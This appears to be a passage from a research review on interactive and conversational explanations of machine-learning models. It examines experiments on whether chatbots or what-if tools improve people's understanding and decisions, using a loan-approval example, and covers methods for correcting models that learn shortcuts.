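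The comparison doesn't show that this order caused the learning, so it isn't a good reason to build the order into a system. Keen participants probably asked more questions and also tried harder on the test, especially as the top 10% received a bonus. Both groups rated the ceteris paribus curves as the least useful explanation, so a designer who relied on ratings might have removed them, even though the good learners had used them much more than the other participants.

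The result may not hold for models with many numerical inputs. In a pilot study with 80 computer science students, participants struggled to remember numerical thresholds from a diabetes model and apply them to new patients. Mindlin and colleagues therefore switched to data with mostly categorical inputs, such as occupation. The loan model has only numerical inputs, so an officer might find it harder to learn than this experiment suggests.

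### Talking to an expert

A menu can only include questions its designers thought of. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023; journal version 2025), Zhang, Yang and Li let participants ask anything. Participants believed they were chatting with an AI system, but a machine-learning expert was typing the replies.

The 120 participants were students and staff at a university. They saw explanations of image classifiers from either LIME, which outlines the parts of the image that mattered, or Grad-CAM, which colours them as a heatmap. Half then discussed an example with the expert, while the other half studied it alone for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation. Before and after this session, participants looked at five images and chose the most accurate of three classifiers for each. The classifiers gave identical answers, so participants had to choose by comparing the explanations.

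| Method and session | Correct choices before | Correct choices after | Felt understanding before (1–7) | Felt understanding after (1–7) | Trust before (1–7) | Trust after (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, expert | 38% | 53% | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| LIME, alone | 37% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Grad-CAM, expert | 82% | 92% | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Grad-CAM, alone | 81% | 79% | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

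With either method, talking with the expert improved accuracy by about 12 percentage points more than studying alone, or roughly 0.6 of an image out of five. Participants' sense of their own understanding rose more noticeably but was a poor guide to their performance. People who had discussed LIME with the expert rated their understanding at 5.3 out of 7 but still chose the wrong classifier almost half the time. Before the conversation, Grad-CAM users chose correctly 82% of the time but felt no surer than LIME users, who scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

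The questions people asked help explain why conversation worked. Of the 397 questions, 186 were about what explanation methods are and how they work, and only 16 were about how to read the diagrams. Several participants thought a heatmap recorded the animal's body heat, and one asked how the system could measure heat from a picture. Others thought LIME was the classifier itself. The experts often could not have predicted such questions, so a menu would probably have left them out.

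A human expert can recognise and correct a misconception about heat, and seldom gets basic facts about machine learning wrong. A chatbot may miss the misconception, or give a false answer as fluently as a true one. The experiment therefore provides an upper reference for what conversation can achieve when the answers are good. It does not test whether a machine can provide such a conversation.

The result with an expert is not a strict ceiling for chatbots, however. *Conversational Explanations*, which involved some of the same researchers, replaced the expert with the chatbot EMCEE and found a 19-percentage-point advantage over studying alone. The study was small, so it doesn't show that EMCEE is better than an expert. It partly replicates the benefit of conversation, though a replication by unconnected researchers would be more convincing.

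The rise in people's trust in the explanation method is harder to interpret. Some increase was reasonable, because Zhang and colleagues had chosen images for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations. But they did not test whether trust would also rise when an explanation misrepresented its classifier.

### Questions an explanation can't answer

People can read an explanation correctly and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. Suppose the loan officer wants to know which input counted most against the refused applicant. The attributions show that it was income, when the applicant is compared with the average applicant. If the officer has only the counterfactual, which cuts the debt by 1.5, she may conclude that it was debt. If she has only the individual conditional expectation curves, she may choose missed payments, which have the largest weight and so the steepest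 curve.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, call such conclusions out-of-scope inferences. In interviews, they showed nine laypeople an attribution, a counterfactual and a set of conditional expectation curves for a man who wanted a higher credit limit. They asked which inputs had mattered most, whether a given input had helped or hurt, what raising it would do, and what he could change to get a better score. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions.

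Participants usually understood what an explanation showed. When it didn't contain the answer, they rarely noticed, and they made up a rule for working it out. All nine participants judged an input's importance from the slope or shape of its curve, and seven assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important. One reasoned that inputs with negative attributions must be too low and should be increased, which would mean that the refused loan applicant, whose debt has an attribution of −0.8, should borrow more.

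Xuan and colleagues call the explanations "leaky", a term they adapt from software engineering. An explanation stays simple by leaving out how it was made. But without those details, a user who wants to know something the explanation doesn't cover can't tell that it doesn't cover it, so she fills the gap with her own assumptions.

Access to more explanations did not reliably help. A dashboard showing all three together contained the answer to every question, but participants tended to stick with one favourite and use the others to confirm what they already thought. They then tried a chatbot that, much like SimXAI, answered each question by running a suitable explanation method. The chatbot made the right information easier to find, but people often kept their earlier misreading. One participant saw a correct attribution and still insisted that they would rather use the curves. With nine people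 and no comparison group, the interviews can't show how often this happens, but they show that people can get a correct answer from a chatbot and still hold the misunderstanding that led to their question.

The researchers then built a chatbot called Explanation Navigator to correct such mistakes. It compares each question with a written description of what the current explanation can and can't show. If the officer looked at the curves and asked which input mattered most, the chatbot would tell her that the curves show what happens when one input changes, not how much each input contributed to the refusal, and then show her the attributions.

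An online experiment with 316 people compared three groups. The first saw only an explanation and a brief note on its purpose. The second could also use a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits. The third had the full Navigator, which also supplied a fitting explanation. All participants explored two applicants, then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The explanation did not contain the answers to six of the questions, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation".

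| | Explanation only | Chatbot states limits | Chatbot states limits and supplies a fitting explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions recognised, attributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised, conditional expectation curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Answerable questions correct, attributions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Average minutes, both explanation types | 10.1 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

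(The paper's overall scores don't quite match its separate ones. The separate scores for people who saw only attributions imply an overall score of 44%, but the paper reports 49%.)

The test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, for much the same reason that measuring discrimination requires both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always chose "cannot tell" would get every unanswerable question right and score 60% overall, higher than either group that saw only an explanation. If the chatbots had only made people more cautious, scores on the answerable questions would have fallen. With attributions, those scores rose by about 12 points, so people seem to have learned to tell which questions they could answer.

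This is the largest improvement in the four experiments, but the test favored the Navigator. The researchers included common misreadings from the interviews in the chatbot's descriptions, and the quiz tested many of the same ones. No group read a list of each explanation's limits. Xuan and colleagues argue that showing every limit at the start would burden users, which is plausible, but a few well-chosen warnings beside the chart might have worked nearly as well. The experiment also left out the ordinary chatbot from the interviews, which supplied a fitting explanation without stating any limits, so we can't tell how much a fitting explanation helps on its own.

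Participants had to ask at least five questions about each of the two applicants, or ten in total. On average they asked 11.4 with the simpler chatbot and 12.1 with the full Navigator, so few went far beyond the minimum. A language model classified 77.5% of the questions as asking for something the current explanation couldn't show. This gave the chatbots many chances to correct people, but a busy loan officer who could skip the conversation might never ask a question that would reveal a misunderstanding.

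Ratings alone would not have shown most of the benefit. People found the explanations about equally easy to understand in all three conditions, even though the Navigator more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions they recognised as unanswerable. With attributions, people whose chatbot only stated the limits rated the explanation as less detailed than those who had no chatbot, probably because they had noticed what was missing, as the chatbot was meant to help them do.

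### Separating choice from time and content

Interaction can improve understanding because people choose what to see, because they see more, or because they spend longer thinking about it. A designer needs to know which of these matters. If extra content is responsible, a better static report might do just as well. The four experiments differ in what they kept equal between the groups:

| Study | What users controlled | Same information? | Same time? |
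|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | The inputs | No, interactive users could see the decision for any case | No, about 4 minutes longer |
| Mindlin and colleagues | Which menu questions to ask | Yes, both groups had the same explanations | Reported only for the whole sample |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any question they liked | No, the expert added answers | Yes, on average |
| Xuan and colleagues | Any question they liked | No, the chatbots added limits or explanations | No, about 6 minutes longer |

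Extra time doesn't seem to be enough to improve understanding. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people who spent 15 minutes alone with an explanation hardly improved. Time also can't account for much of the difference between the two chatbots in the Navigator experiment, because the full version took only half a minute longer on average but raised recognition by a further 16 points for attributions and 26 for curves.

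The right content clearly helps, but adding more doesn't always improve understanding. Mindlin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal in which a fixed combination of several explanations did not significantly improve people's predictions of a model's behaviour. The dashboard interviews are consistent with this. In the Navigator experiment, the useful content answered a question the person had just asked and told her why her current explanation could not answer it. This supports the conversational theory's claim that explanations should fit the listener, but it doesn't show that the user has to direct the exchange. Mindlin and colleagues also cite a study by Axelsson and Skantze in which explanations that adapted to the listener did not consistently produce better understanding than ones that didn't.

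The evidence that choosing which explanations to see improves understanding comes mainly from the experiment by Mindlin and colleagues, the only one in which both groups had the same explanations available. But the interactive group saw one answer at a time while the static group saw a full report, and people may learn better from small portions regardless of who selects them.

A yoked experiment could settle whether choosing the explanations improves understanding. In this design, each participant in one group receives exactly what a partner in the other group chose. Suppose one loan officer asks for the attributions, then the debt curve, then a counterfactual, and spends four minutes on them. Her partner would see the same three explanations in the same order for the same time. If the first officer then predicted the model's decisions on new applicants better than her partner, choosing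 would have helped. If both did equally well, and better than a third officer with a full report, the bank could skip the chatbot and show its staff a short, well-ordered sequence of explanations.

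## Experiments on whether interaction improves decisions

People who understand a model better may still follow its bad advice, so experimenters also need to score people's decisions. The experiments that do this compare interactive explanations with quite different alternatives. None has found that questioning a model clearly improves decisions.

### Editing inputs while deciding

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, gave crowd workers advice from simple linear models on three tasks. In the first, workers used a US defendant's record to predict whether he would break the terms of pretrial release, and in the second, whether he would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options. Each task had 1,296 participants.

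Half of the test cases resembled the model's training data and half did not. The pretrial model, for example, learned only from defendants aged 25 or over, and participants then judged ten defendants of that age and ten younger ones. These are the accuracies of people working without any help and of the models alone:

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
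|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

People with a static explanation saw the model's prediction, with colours marking which inputs counted for and against it. People with an interactive explanation could also edit a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and watch the prediction change. Everyone practised on a few examples first, and different groups got different help during practice and during the test.

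Interactive explanations did not detectably improve accuracy over static ones in any task, on familiar or unfamiliar cases. Seeing the model's predictions helped in the profession task, where the model was much better than people. With 216 people in each group, a rough estimate is that chance would usually shift the difference between two groups by at most three percentage points, so the experiment would probably have detected a large benefit from interaction.

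Interaction also did not make people better at rejecting wrong predictions. In the pretrial task, the group with interactive explanations throughout accepted wrong predictions most often, although not significantly more often than the static group. On familiar cases in that task, it was the only group that agreed with wrong predictions significantly more often than with right ones.

People rejected more of the pretrial model's errors when the cases were unfamiliar, but this does not show that the explanations helped. When the model was wrong, the group that saw neither predictions nor explanations also made judgements that differed from the model's more often in unfamiliar cases than in familiar ones.

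Participants in both defendant tasks were nevertheless more likely to call the model's help useful if they could edit the inputs, but those in the profession task were not. The interactive groups took a median of 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

To look for a reason, Liu and colleagues asked participants which three inputs had most influenced their decisions. In the pretrial task, people with interactive explanations named age and type of offence more often. They named prior convictions less often, though this was one of the three inputs most closely correlated with the outcome. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often, and the researchers worry that interaction reinforced existing biases. Participants may instead have learned from the model to consider race, which was among the inputs most closely correlated with reoffending in that data.

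A pilot study with 15 people suggests a simpler reason. Some participants hardly touched the controls, and others played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The loan officer could have the same difficulty, since knowing the debt level at which the model would switch from refusal to approval doesn't tell her whether the applicant would repay.

### Questioning a loan model

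Gaole He and colleagues tested whether dialogue improves decisions much like the loan officer's. They recruited 306 participants online, and each judged ten loan applications described by 11 details. Participants judged each application twice, before and after seeing the model's recommendation. The researchers chose the applications so that the model was right about seven and wrong about three.

One group saw only the recommendations. The other four could also explore the same five explanation methods, through a dashboard or one of three chatbots. The menu chatbot offered a fixed list of questions. The evaluative chatbot also offered a fixed list, but steered people towards the three details they had given as reasons for their first decision, so that they would compare their reasons with the model's. The language-model chatbot ran on GPT-4 and accepted any typed question.

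| | Advice only | Dashboard | Menu chatbot | Evaluative chatbot | Language-model chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| RAIR + RSR − 1 (arithmetic from the averages) | −0.08 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.22 | −0.41 |
| Average minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored below the 0.70 it would have reached by accepting every recommendation. RSR was significantly lower in all four groups with explanations than in the group without, because people who saw explanations were far more likely to give up a correct initial answer when the model was wrong. Only the menu chatbot significantly raised RAIR. Participants who used the language-model chatbot took the longest and had the lowest RSR, significantly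 lower than that of the dashboard group.

The sums in the fourth row should be read with caution. The experiment had only three wrong recommendations, so each person's RSR is based on at most three cases, and on none if she made the same mistakes as the model on her own. The paper doesn't explain how people without a relevant case were scored. If half of a group had no such case and got a score of 0, a true RSR of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. *User Interaction Dataset* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) contains the study's data and code, so other researchers can recalculate the ratios without those people.

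Accuracy and overall agreement with the model avoid the problem, because they cover all ten decisions for everyone. People with the language-model chatbot agreed with 8.9 of the ten recommendations on average and made 6.3 correct decisions. If they followed $a$ of the seven right recommendations and $b$ of the three wrong ones, then

$$a + b = 8.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad a + (3 - b) = 6.3$$

which gives $a = 6.1$ and $b = 2.8$. The same arithmetic for every group gives these results:

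| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 76% | 70% | +6 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | +1 |
| Menu chatbot | 90% | 87% | +3 |
| Evaluative chatbot | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Language-model chatbot | 87% | 93% | −6 |

Rounding in the published averages could change each difference by about two points, and nobody has tested whether the groups differ on this measure. The figures also include cases where the person agreed with the model from the start. Still, they show the same pattern as the ratios. People given explanations followed more advice of both kinds, and no group became better at telling the two kinds apart.

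Even the small rise in accuracy with the menu chatbot fits this reading. Participants who used it agreed with the model 89% of the time, compared with 74% in the advice-only group. When the model is right 70% of the time, following an extra 15% of its recommendations at random adds 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 15 = 6 points of accuracy, and the actual rise was 5 points.

### What the loan experiment can and can't show

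The hypothesis tests don't support the abstract's claim that the conversational interface can bring about "a better understanding of the AI system" than the dashboard. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the interfaces. On an objective measure, which compared the details each person considered most important with SHAP's ranking, the language-model group did significantly worse than the other three. The evidence for higher trust, which the abstract also claims, is weak. Scores on one of three trust scales were higher with the dashboard and the two rule-based chatbots than with advice alone, but trust did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the chatbots.

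People who scored higher on the objective measure of understanding made more accurate decisions (a correlation of 0.33) but had a lower RSR (−0.30). Someone who adopts the model's reasons will tend to adopt its answers too, including the wrong ones, so the measure may partly reflect agreement with the model rather than understanding.

He and colleagues suspect that the illusion of explanatory depth caused the over-reliance. People who felt that the explanations had improved their understanding of the influential details had a lower RSR, with a correlation of −0.29. However, people inclined to trust automation gave higher ratings and followed more advice, which could produce the correlation without any illusion.

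The result for the language-model chatbot is also less secure than the others. The researchers added this group after preregistering the study, so the hypotheses and analyses they had publicly fixed covered only the other four groups. They recruited its 61 members as a follow-up, so these participants may have differed from the rest in ways that random assignment would have evened out. The group's RSR was low enough to take seriously, but the result needs a replication with all the groups recruited together.

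Free conversation may have made matters worse by letting participants ask the chatbot for its own opinion. They sent it 1,946 messages, about three per application, and roughly 40% of these came from a list of suggested questions. Some people asked whether it considered the applicant creditworthy. If the chatbot bases its answer on the AI model's explanations, it will usually agree with the model, and the loan officer could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation. The study doesn't report how often such an exchange changed a decision, so this is only a possible mechanism.

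More fundamentally, no group received a static explanation. All four explanation groups could choose what to see, so comparing them with advice alone tests explanation and interaction together. A fixed report might have lowered RSR just as much, since written explanations that participants could not question also raised reliance in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues.

The comparison between the dashboard and the menu chatbot isolates the effect of the chat format better, but its result is inconclusive. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the chatbot could plausibly have changed accuracy by between −2 and +6 percentage points, and RSR by between −0.21 and +0.09. The experiment gives good evidence that people using these tools over-relied on the model, but not that chat is worse than a dashboard.

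### When people can see that the model is wrong

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) chose a task in which ordinary knowledge is enough to spot a model's errors. Lay people have little such knowledge when judging a stranger's loan application, for example. Participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour from details such as the weather, season and time of day. The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it learned some implausible patterns, such as more rentals in high winds.

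All 42 participants could see the model's predictions and a curve for each input. Half also had a language-model chatbot that could query the model, and the other half had a fixed list of questions and answers about how to read the curves. They practised on 16 cases and learned the true number of rentals each time. Then they predicted rentals for new cases without the chatbot or the list, for a bonus that depended on their accuracy.

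| | Chatbot | Fixed questions and answers | Model alone or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in rentals | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 (model) |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Weak regions of the model identified | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

Participants as a whole beat the model by a clear margin, unlike those in the loan experiment. None of the differences between the chatbot and the fixed list was significant. Because the observed effect was small, Kruschel and colleagues would not expect a much larger sample to change this result substantially.

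That conclusion doesn't follow, because an effect measured on 42 people is very uncertain. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 10 rentals less error with the chatbot to about 15 rentals more. People improved on the model by 21 rentals on average, so the data are compatible with the chatbot increasing that improvement by nearly half or eliminating most of it. The researchers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 rentals. A larger study might well find no difference too, but we can't predict that from this one.

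It is also unclear how much the explanations contributed. The experiment had no unassisted group, so the improvement could have come from the feedback during practice or from knowing that few people cycle in strong winds. The chatbot was unavailable in the final phase, so the experiment tested what people had retained from it, whereas someone using a chatbot at work, such as a loan officer, could keep asking questions while deciding.

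### When the answers are always right

Some dialogue systems help people work out a solution instead of advising them on one. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon. Participants had 19 possible goals, each worth a certain number of points, and too little time for all of them. A planning program could tell them which goals conflicted. For example, if someone asked how to fit in cooking dinner, it might answer that they would have to drop the children's sports match.

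One group picked questions from a menu and got template answers. The other could type their own questions or choose from ones a language model suggested, and a language model also worded the answers. The planning program computed the conflicts for both groups. Neither the program nor the language models had access to the points, so participants had to weigh the goals themselves.

After up to 15 minutes, the language-model group averaged 20.8 points out of 27 and the template group 20.5. The difference was not significant, and the spread of the scores suggests that the true effect of the language model lies between a loss of 1.2 points and a gain of 1.8. The paper nevertheless refers to evidence of better performance with the language model. The language-model group did find the explanations more helpful than the template group did, and this difference was significant. Liu and colleagues had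 found much the same for interactive explanations.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that people who asked the language model more questions also made better plans, with a correlation of 0.33, while the template group showed no such pattern. The correlation doesn't show that asking questions improved the plans. Keen or capable participants may have asked more and also planned better, although one would then expect a similar pattern in the template group.

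Users of the language model asked 11 questions on average, half as many as the menu users, because one typed question could cover every remaining goal, but the total time was about the same. Both versions were interactive, so the study only compares two ways of asking questions. It also can't measure how well people discriminate between correct and incorrect recommendations, because there were no recommendations to accept or reject.

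### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are side by side:

| Study | Interactive version | Compared with | Did decisions improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Editing inputs | Static explanation | No detectable difference |
| He and colleagues | Dashboard or chatbots | Advice alone | No; more wrong advice followed |
| He and colleagues | Chatbots | Dashboard | No; more wrong advice followed with the language model |
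| Kruschel and colleagues | Chatbot | Fixed questions and answers | No detectable difference |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Language-model dialogue | Menu and templates | No detectable difference |

The only comparison between explanations and advice alone showed a large change in behaviour for the worse. When both groups had some explanation, the differences between them were mostly too small to detect. This pattern suggests that having an explanation affects people's behaviour much more than its format does, although the language-model chatbot may be an exception.

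Whether people can outperform the model depends more on what they know than on the interface. Bicycle riders can recognise an implausible prediction about the wind. In the pretrial task, people alone were right about 56% of the time on unfamiliar cases and the model 55%, so people had little knowledge with which to correct the model, and its predictions could do little to improve their decisions. Explanations can't make up for this lack of knowledge. They could show a participant that the model had given weight to a defendant's age, but she had no better information about how much weight age deserved.

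The AI's accuracy also affects what an experiment can detect. The loan model was wrong only three times, which left little data on how people handle bad advice. Kruschel and colleagues showed participants as many poor predictions as good ones during practice, which makes errors easier to study but may make people more suspicious of the AI than they would be at work.

How much people used the tools may also have affected the results. The loan chatbots required at least two kinds of explanation in each conversation, even for applications that a participant found easy. This could have given participants answers to questions they didn't have, and each answer was another reason to accept the recommendation. In the bicycle study, assistance was optional and people made only modest use of it, which would hide a benefit for those who needed it. For bank staff, using a chatbot would presumably be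 closer to optional, and they would skip it in most cases.

Almost everyone in these experiments was a lay person working online for a small payment. Loan officers have seen many applicants default or repay, so they might ask better questions and stick with a sound first decision, but they might also be in a hurry. Their expertise is a reason to test whether dialogue would help them rather than assume it.

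### Giving dialogue something to add

Supporters of conversational explanation can fairly object that dialogue had little to add in most of these tasks. Participants saw all the details of an application on the screen, had no information that the model lacked, and could not check the answers against anything. Under those conditions, a conversation can only restate the model's reasons, which may well be persuasive. Kruschel and colleagues similarly suggest that the curves in their own study may already have been clear enough.

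The objection has some force, and the loan model shows what a more suitable task would look like. Suppose the officer knows from a colleague that the bank recorded one applicant's missed payment by mistake. The model still counts it. She needs to know whether correcting the record would change the recommendation, and the answer depends on the applicant:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Score with the false record | Score with a clean record |
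|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 14 | −0.7, refuse | 0.3, lend |
| B | 20 | 14 | −1.3, refuse | −0.3, refuse |

If the corrected model is the standard, an officer who overrides the model whenever she finds a mistake would be right about A and wrong about B. The static attribution table would mislead her about A because it shows the missed payment contributing only −0.5 relative to the average applicant, so removing that contribution appears to leave a score of −0.2. Asking "and if she had never missed a payment?" gives the correct answer for both applicants.

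A static report could include this answer too, but it would be very long if it covered every correction the officer might need to make, such as a recent raise, a paid-off debt, or both. Interaction has an advantage here, but the advantage comes from the what-if query, which a screen with three editable boxes could provide just as well as a chatbot could.

An experiment could build on such cases. Some participants would get private notes about applicants, and the experimenters would know which notes should change the decision. Other notes would be true but make no difference, as with applicant B, to catch people who just override the advice more often. The experimenters would randomly assign each participant to one of four groups: advice alone, a static report, a what-if screen or a dialogue. The last three would use the same explanation methods. Each group would also judge some applicants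 without notes, to separate the effect of the notes from that of the interface. If the defenders are right, dialogue should help people tell good advice from bad when they have useful information to add, and make little difference otherwise. A rise in reliance on the advice across every kind of case would support the persuasion account.

The experiment would have to be larger than most so far. If RAIR and RSR vary between people as much as they did in the loan experiment, and independently of each other, an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.15 in their sum would require about 270 people per group. Giving each person more cases would reduce that number, especially more cases with wrong advice, because these are the scarcest.

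Kruschel and colleagues plan a full study that covers part of this. It will vary whether people see the curves, whether they get feedback, and whether they have a chatbot, a fixed list or no assistance. It will also use a more realistic error rate. Comparison with the group that has no assistance should show whether the chatbot or the list improves on feedback alone. But the study will not test the loan officer's best reason for asking a question unless some participants have information that the model lacks.

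## Teaching a model by correcting its explanations

In the experiments on understanding and decisions, people could question a model but not change it. Explanatory interactive learning lets the user correct an explanation and retrains the model on the correction. If this works, the model's advice improves, even for colleagues who never look at an explanation.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

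A model can be accurate because of a coincidence in its training data. For example, if a hospital scans its sickest patients on a machine that prints a small mark on every image, a model trained on the hospital's scans may learn to detect the mark instead of diseased tissue. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people watching him.

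*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a model for pneumonia patients that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of returning to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had received better care, which improved their outcomes in the data.

Accuracy tests miss such shortcuts when the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. Checking the labels doesn't help either, because the labels are correct.

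The loan model could pick up a shortcut too. Suppose the bank retrains it on records that also state whether each applicant lives in a certain postcode. By chance, everyone in that postcode has missed one payment and everyone outside it has missed none. The records can't show which of the two matters, only that their weights must add up to −1.0, the old weight for a missed payment. Training usually favours small weights, so it gives each a weight of −0.5.

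All the past applicants get the same scores as before, but new applicants may get different ones. The last column shows the scores after either correction described below.

| New applicant | Original model | With the shortcut | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 26, debt 14, no missed payments, in the postcode | 0.3, lend | −0.2, refuse | 0.2, lend |
| Income 30, debt 14, one missed payment, outside the postcode | −0.3, refuse | 0.2, lend | −0.2, refuse |

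### The correction loop

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposed explanatory interactive learning. The system selects a case, often one on which the model is uncertain, and shows the user the model's prediction with an explanation. If both are right, the user does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, they supply the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation relies on something irrelevant, they mark the irrelevant part. The system then retrains the model and selects another case.

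In the loan case, the officer would see a refusal she agrees with and an explanation that lists the postcode among the reasons. She would mark the postcode as a reason that should not count, and the system would then have to change the model in response. The two main methods do this differently.

### Penalising the marked inputs

Ross and colleagues add the user's marks to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

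$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 +\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is small when the model gives high probabilities to the correct answers. For case $n$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$.

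The middle term corrects the model's reasons by penalising reliance on inputs the user has marked as irrelevant. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the user has marked input $d$ as irrelevant in case $n$, and 0 otherwise. The derivative, or input gradient, measures how much the model's output would change if that input changed slightly. Squaring it penalises influence in either direction. Unmarked inputs add nothing to this term, so the user can mark only a few cases.

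The last term keeps the model's weights $\theta_i$ small, as in ordinary training. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the second and third terms count.

For the loan model, the arithmetic is simpler if the penalty applies to the gradient of the score. For the postcode, this gradient is its weight. If the model must reproduce all the past scores, the postcode's weight is $-\lambda_2/(2\lambda_2+\lambda_1)$. Without a penalty, this is −0.5. If $\lambda_1$ is eight times $\lambda_2$, it is −0.1, and the missed payment has the remaining −0.9.

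Developers can't choose $\lambda_1$ in the usual way, by checking accuracy on held-out records, because those records contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size. They found that changing it from there by a factor of ten made little difference, but that a far larger penalty reduced the model's predictions to guesswork.

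The penalty applies when the model relies on inputs marked as irrelevant, but there is no reward for relying on the right ones. Ross and colleagues chose this approach because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient of a relevant input should be. If nobody knows which inputs are irrelevant, they suggest training a series of models, each penalised for using the inputs that mattered most to earlier models, and asking an expert to pick the one with the most sensible reasons.

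### Turning a correction into new examples

Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, adds training examples instead of changing the loss. It copies the case, changes the part the user marked and keeps the label. The new value can be random, a chosen alternative or a value from another example of the same class. The copies are called counterexamples because a model that relies on the marked part will get some of them wrong.

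An applicant outside the postcode has an income of 24, a debt of 14 and no missed payments. She scores 0.1, so the bank lends to her. CAIPI adds a copy of her who lives inside the postcode, also labelled "lend". The model with the shortcut scores this copy −0.4, which means a refusal. For the copy to score at least 0, the postcode's weight can be no lower than −0.1. The two weights must still add up to −1.0 to fit the past records, so the model with the smallest weights again has −0.1 for the postcode and −0.9 for the missed payment.

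The choice of applicant matters. If someone scores 0.7 outside the postcode, their copy inside it would score 0.2, which already agrees with the label, so the model would learn nothing from it. Teso and Kersting likewise note that only counterexamples at the edge of the permitted margin affect the result for the linear classifiers they analyse, and they suggest generating just the influential ones.

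CAIPI works with any kind of model, whereas the gradient penalty needs one with usable gradients. But CAIPI needs a sensible way to vary the marked part. It is easy to switch a postcode, but much harder to remove a scanner's mark from an image without leaving other traces.

If the postcode is the only suspicious column, the bank could delete it and retrain. Corrections are more useful for images, where a mark may appear in a different place each time and the pixels it covers in one scan may show tissue in the next. Ross and colleagues also prefer a penalty to deletion because people's markings may be imprecise.

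### Tests with known shortcuts

To test their penalty, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a random corner of each image in a standard set of handwritten digits. In the training images, the square's shade revealed the digit, which gave the network a shortcut, but in the test images the shade was random. A network trained on these images classified 99.6% of the training images correctly, but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as when it was trained and tested on the ordinary digits.

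Teso and Kersting did the same with pictures of clothing. Without corrections, the network's test accuracy was 48%. Adding one counterexample for each training image raised it to 82%, and adding three or five per image raised it to 85%, about the same accuracy as with the gradient penalty.

These tests show that the methods can remove a shortcut when somebody knows exactly where it is. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) studied a more realistic case, in which nobody had planted the shortcut. They photographed discs cut from sugar beet leaves and trained networks to tell healthy discs from ones infected with a fungus. One network used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. It reached 99% accuracy, which was suspiciously high for a difficult task.

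Heatmaps showed why. For infected leaves, the network was relying on the agar, the nutrient gel under the disc, which reflected light differently when the leaf was infected. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid basis for a prediction, so the researchers marked everything outside the leaf and retrained the network with a version of the gradient penalty. Its accuracy fell to 95%. Some drop was expected, because the agar differed in the same way in the test images and the network could no longer use that difference.

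Schramowski and colleagues therefore replaced the background in the test images in two ways:

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

These figures average the accuracy for healthy and infected leaves, so 50% is no better than guessing. The correction made the network less dependent on the agar, but anyone who compared the two models only on the original images would have wrongly concluded that the original model was better.

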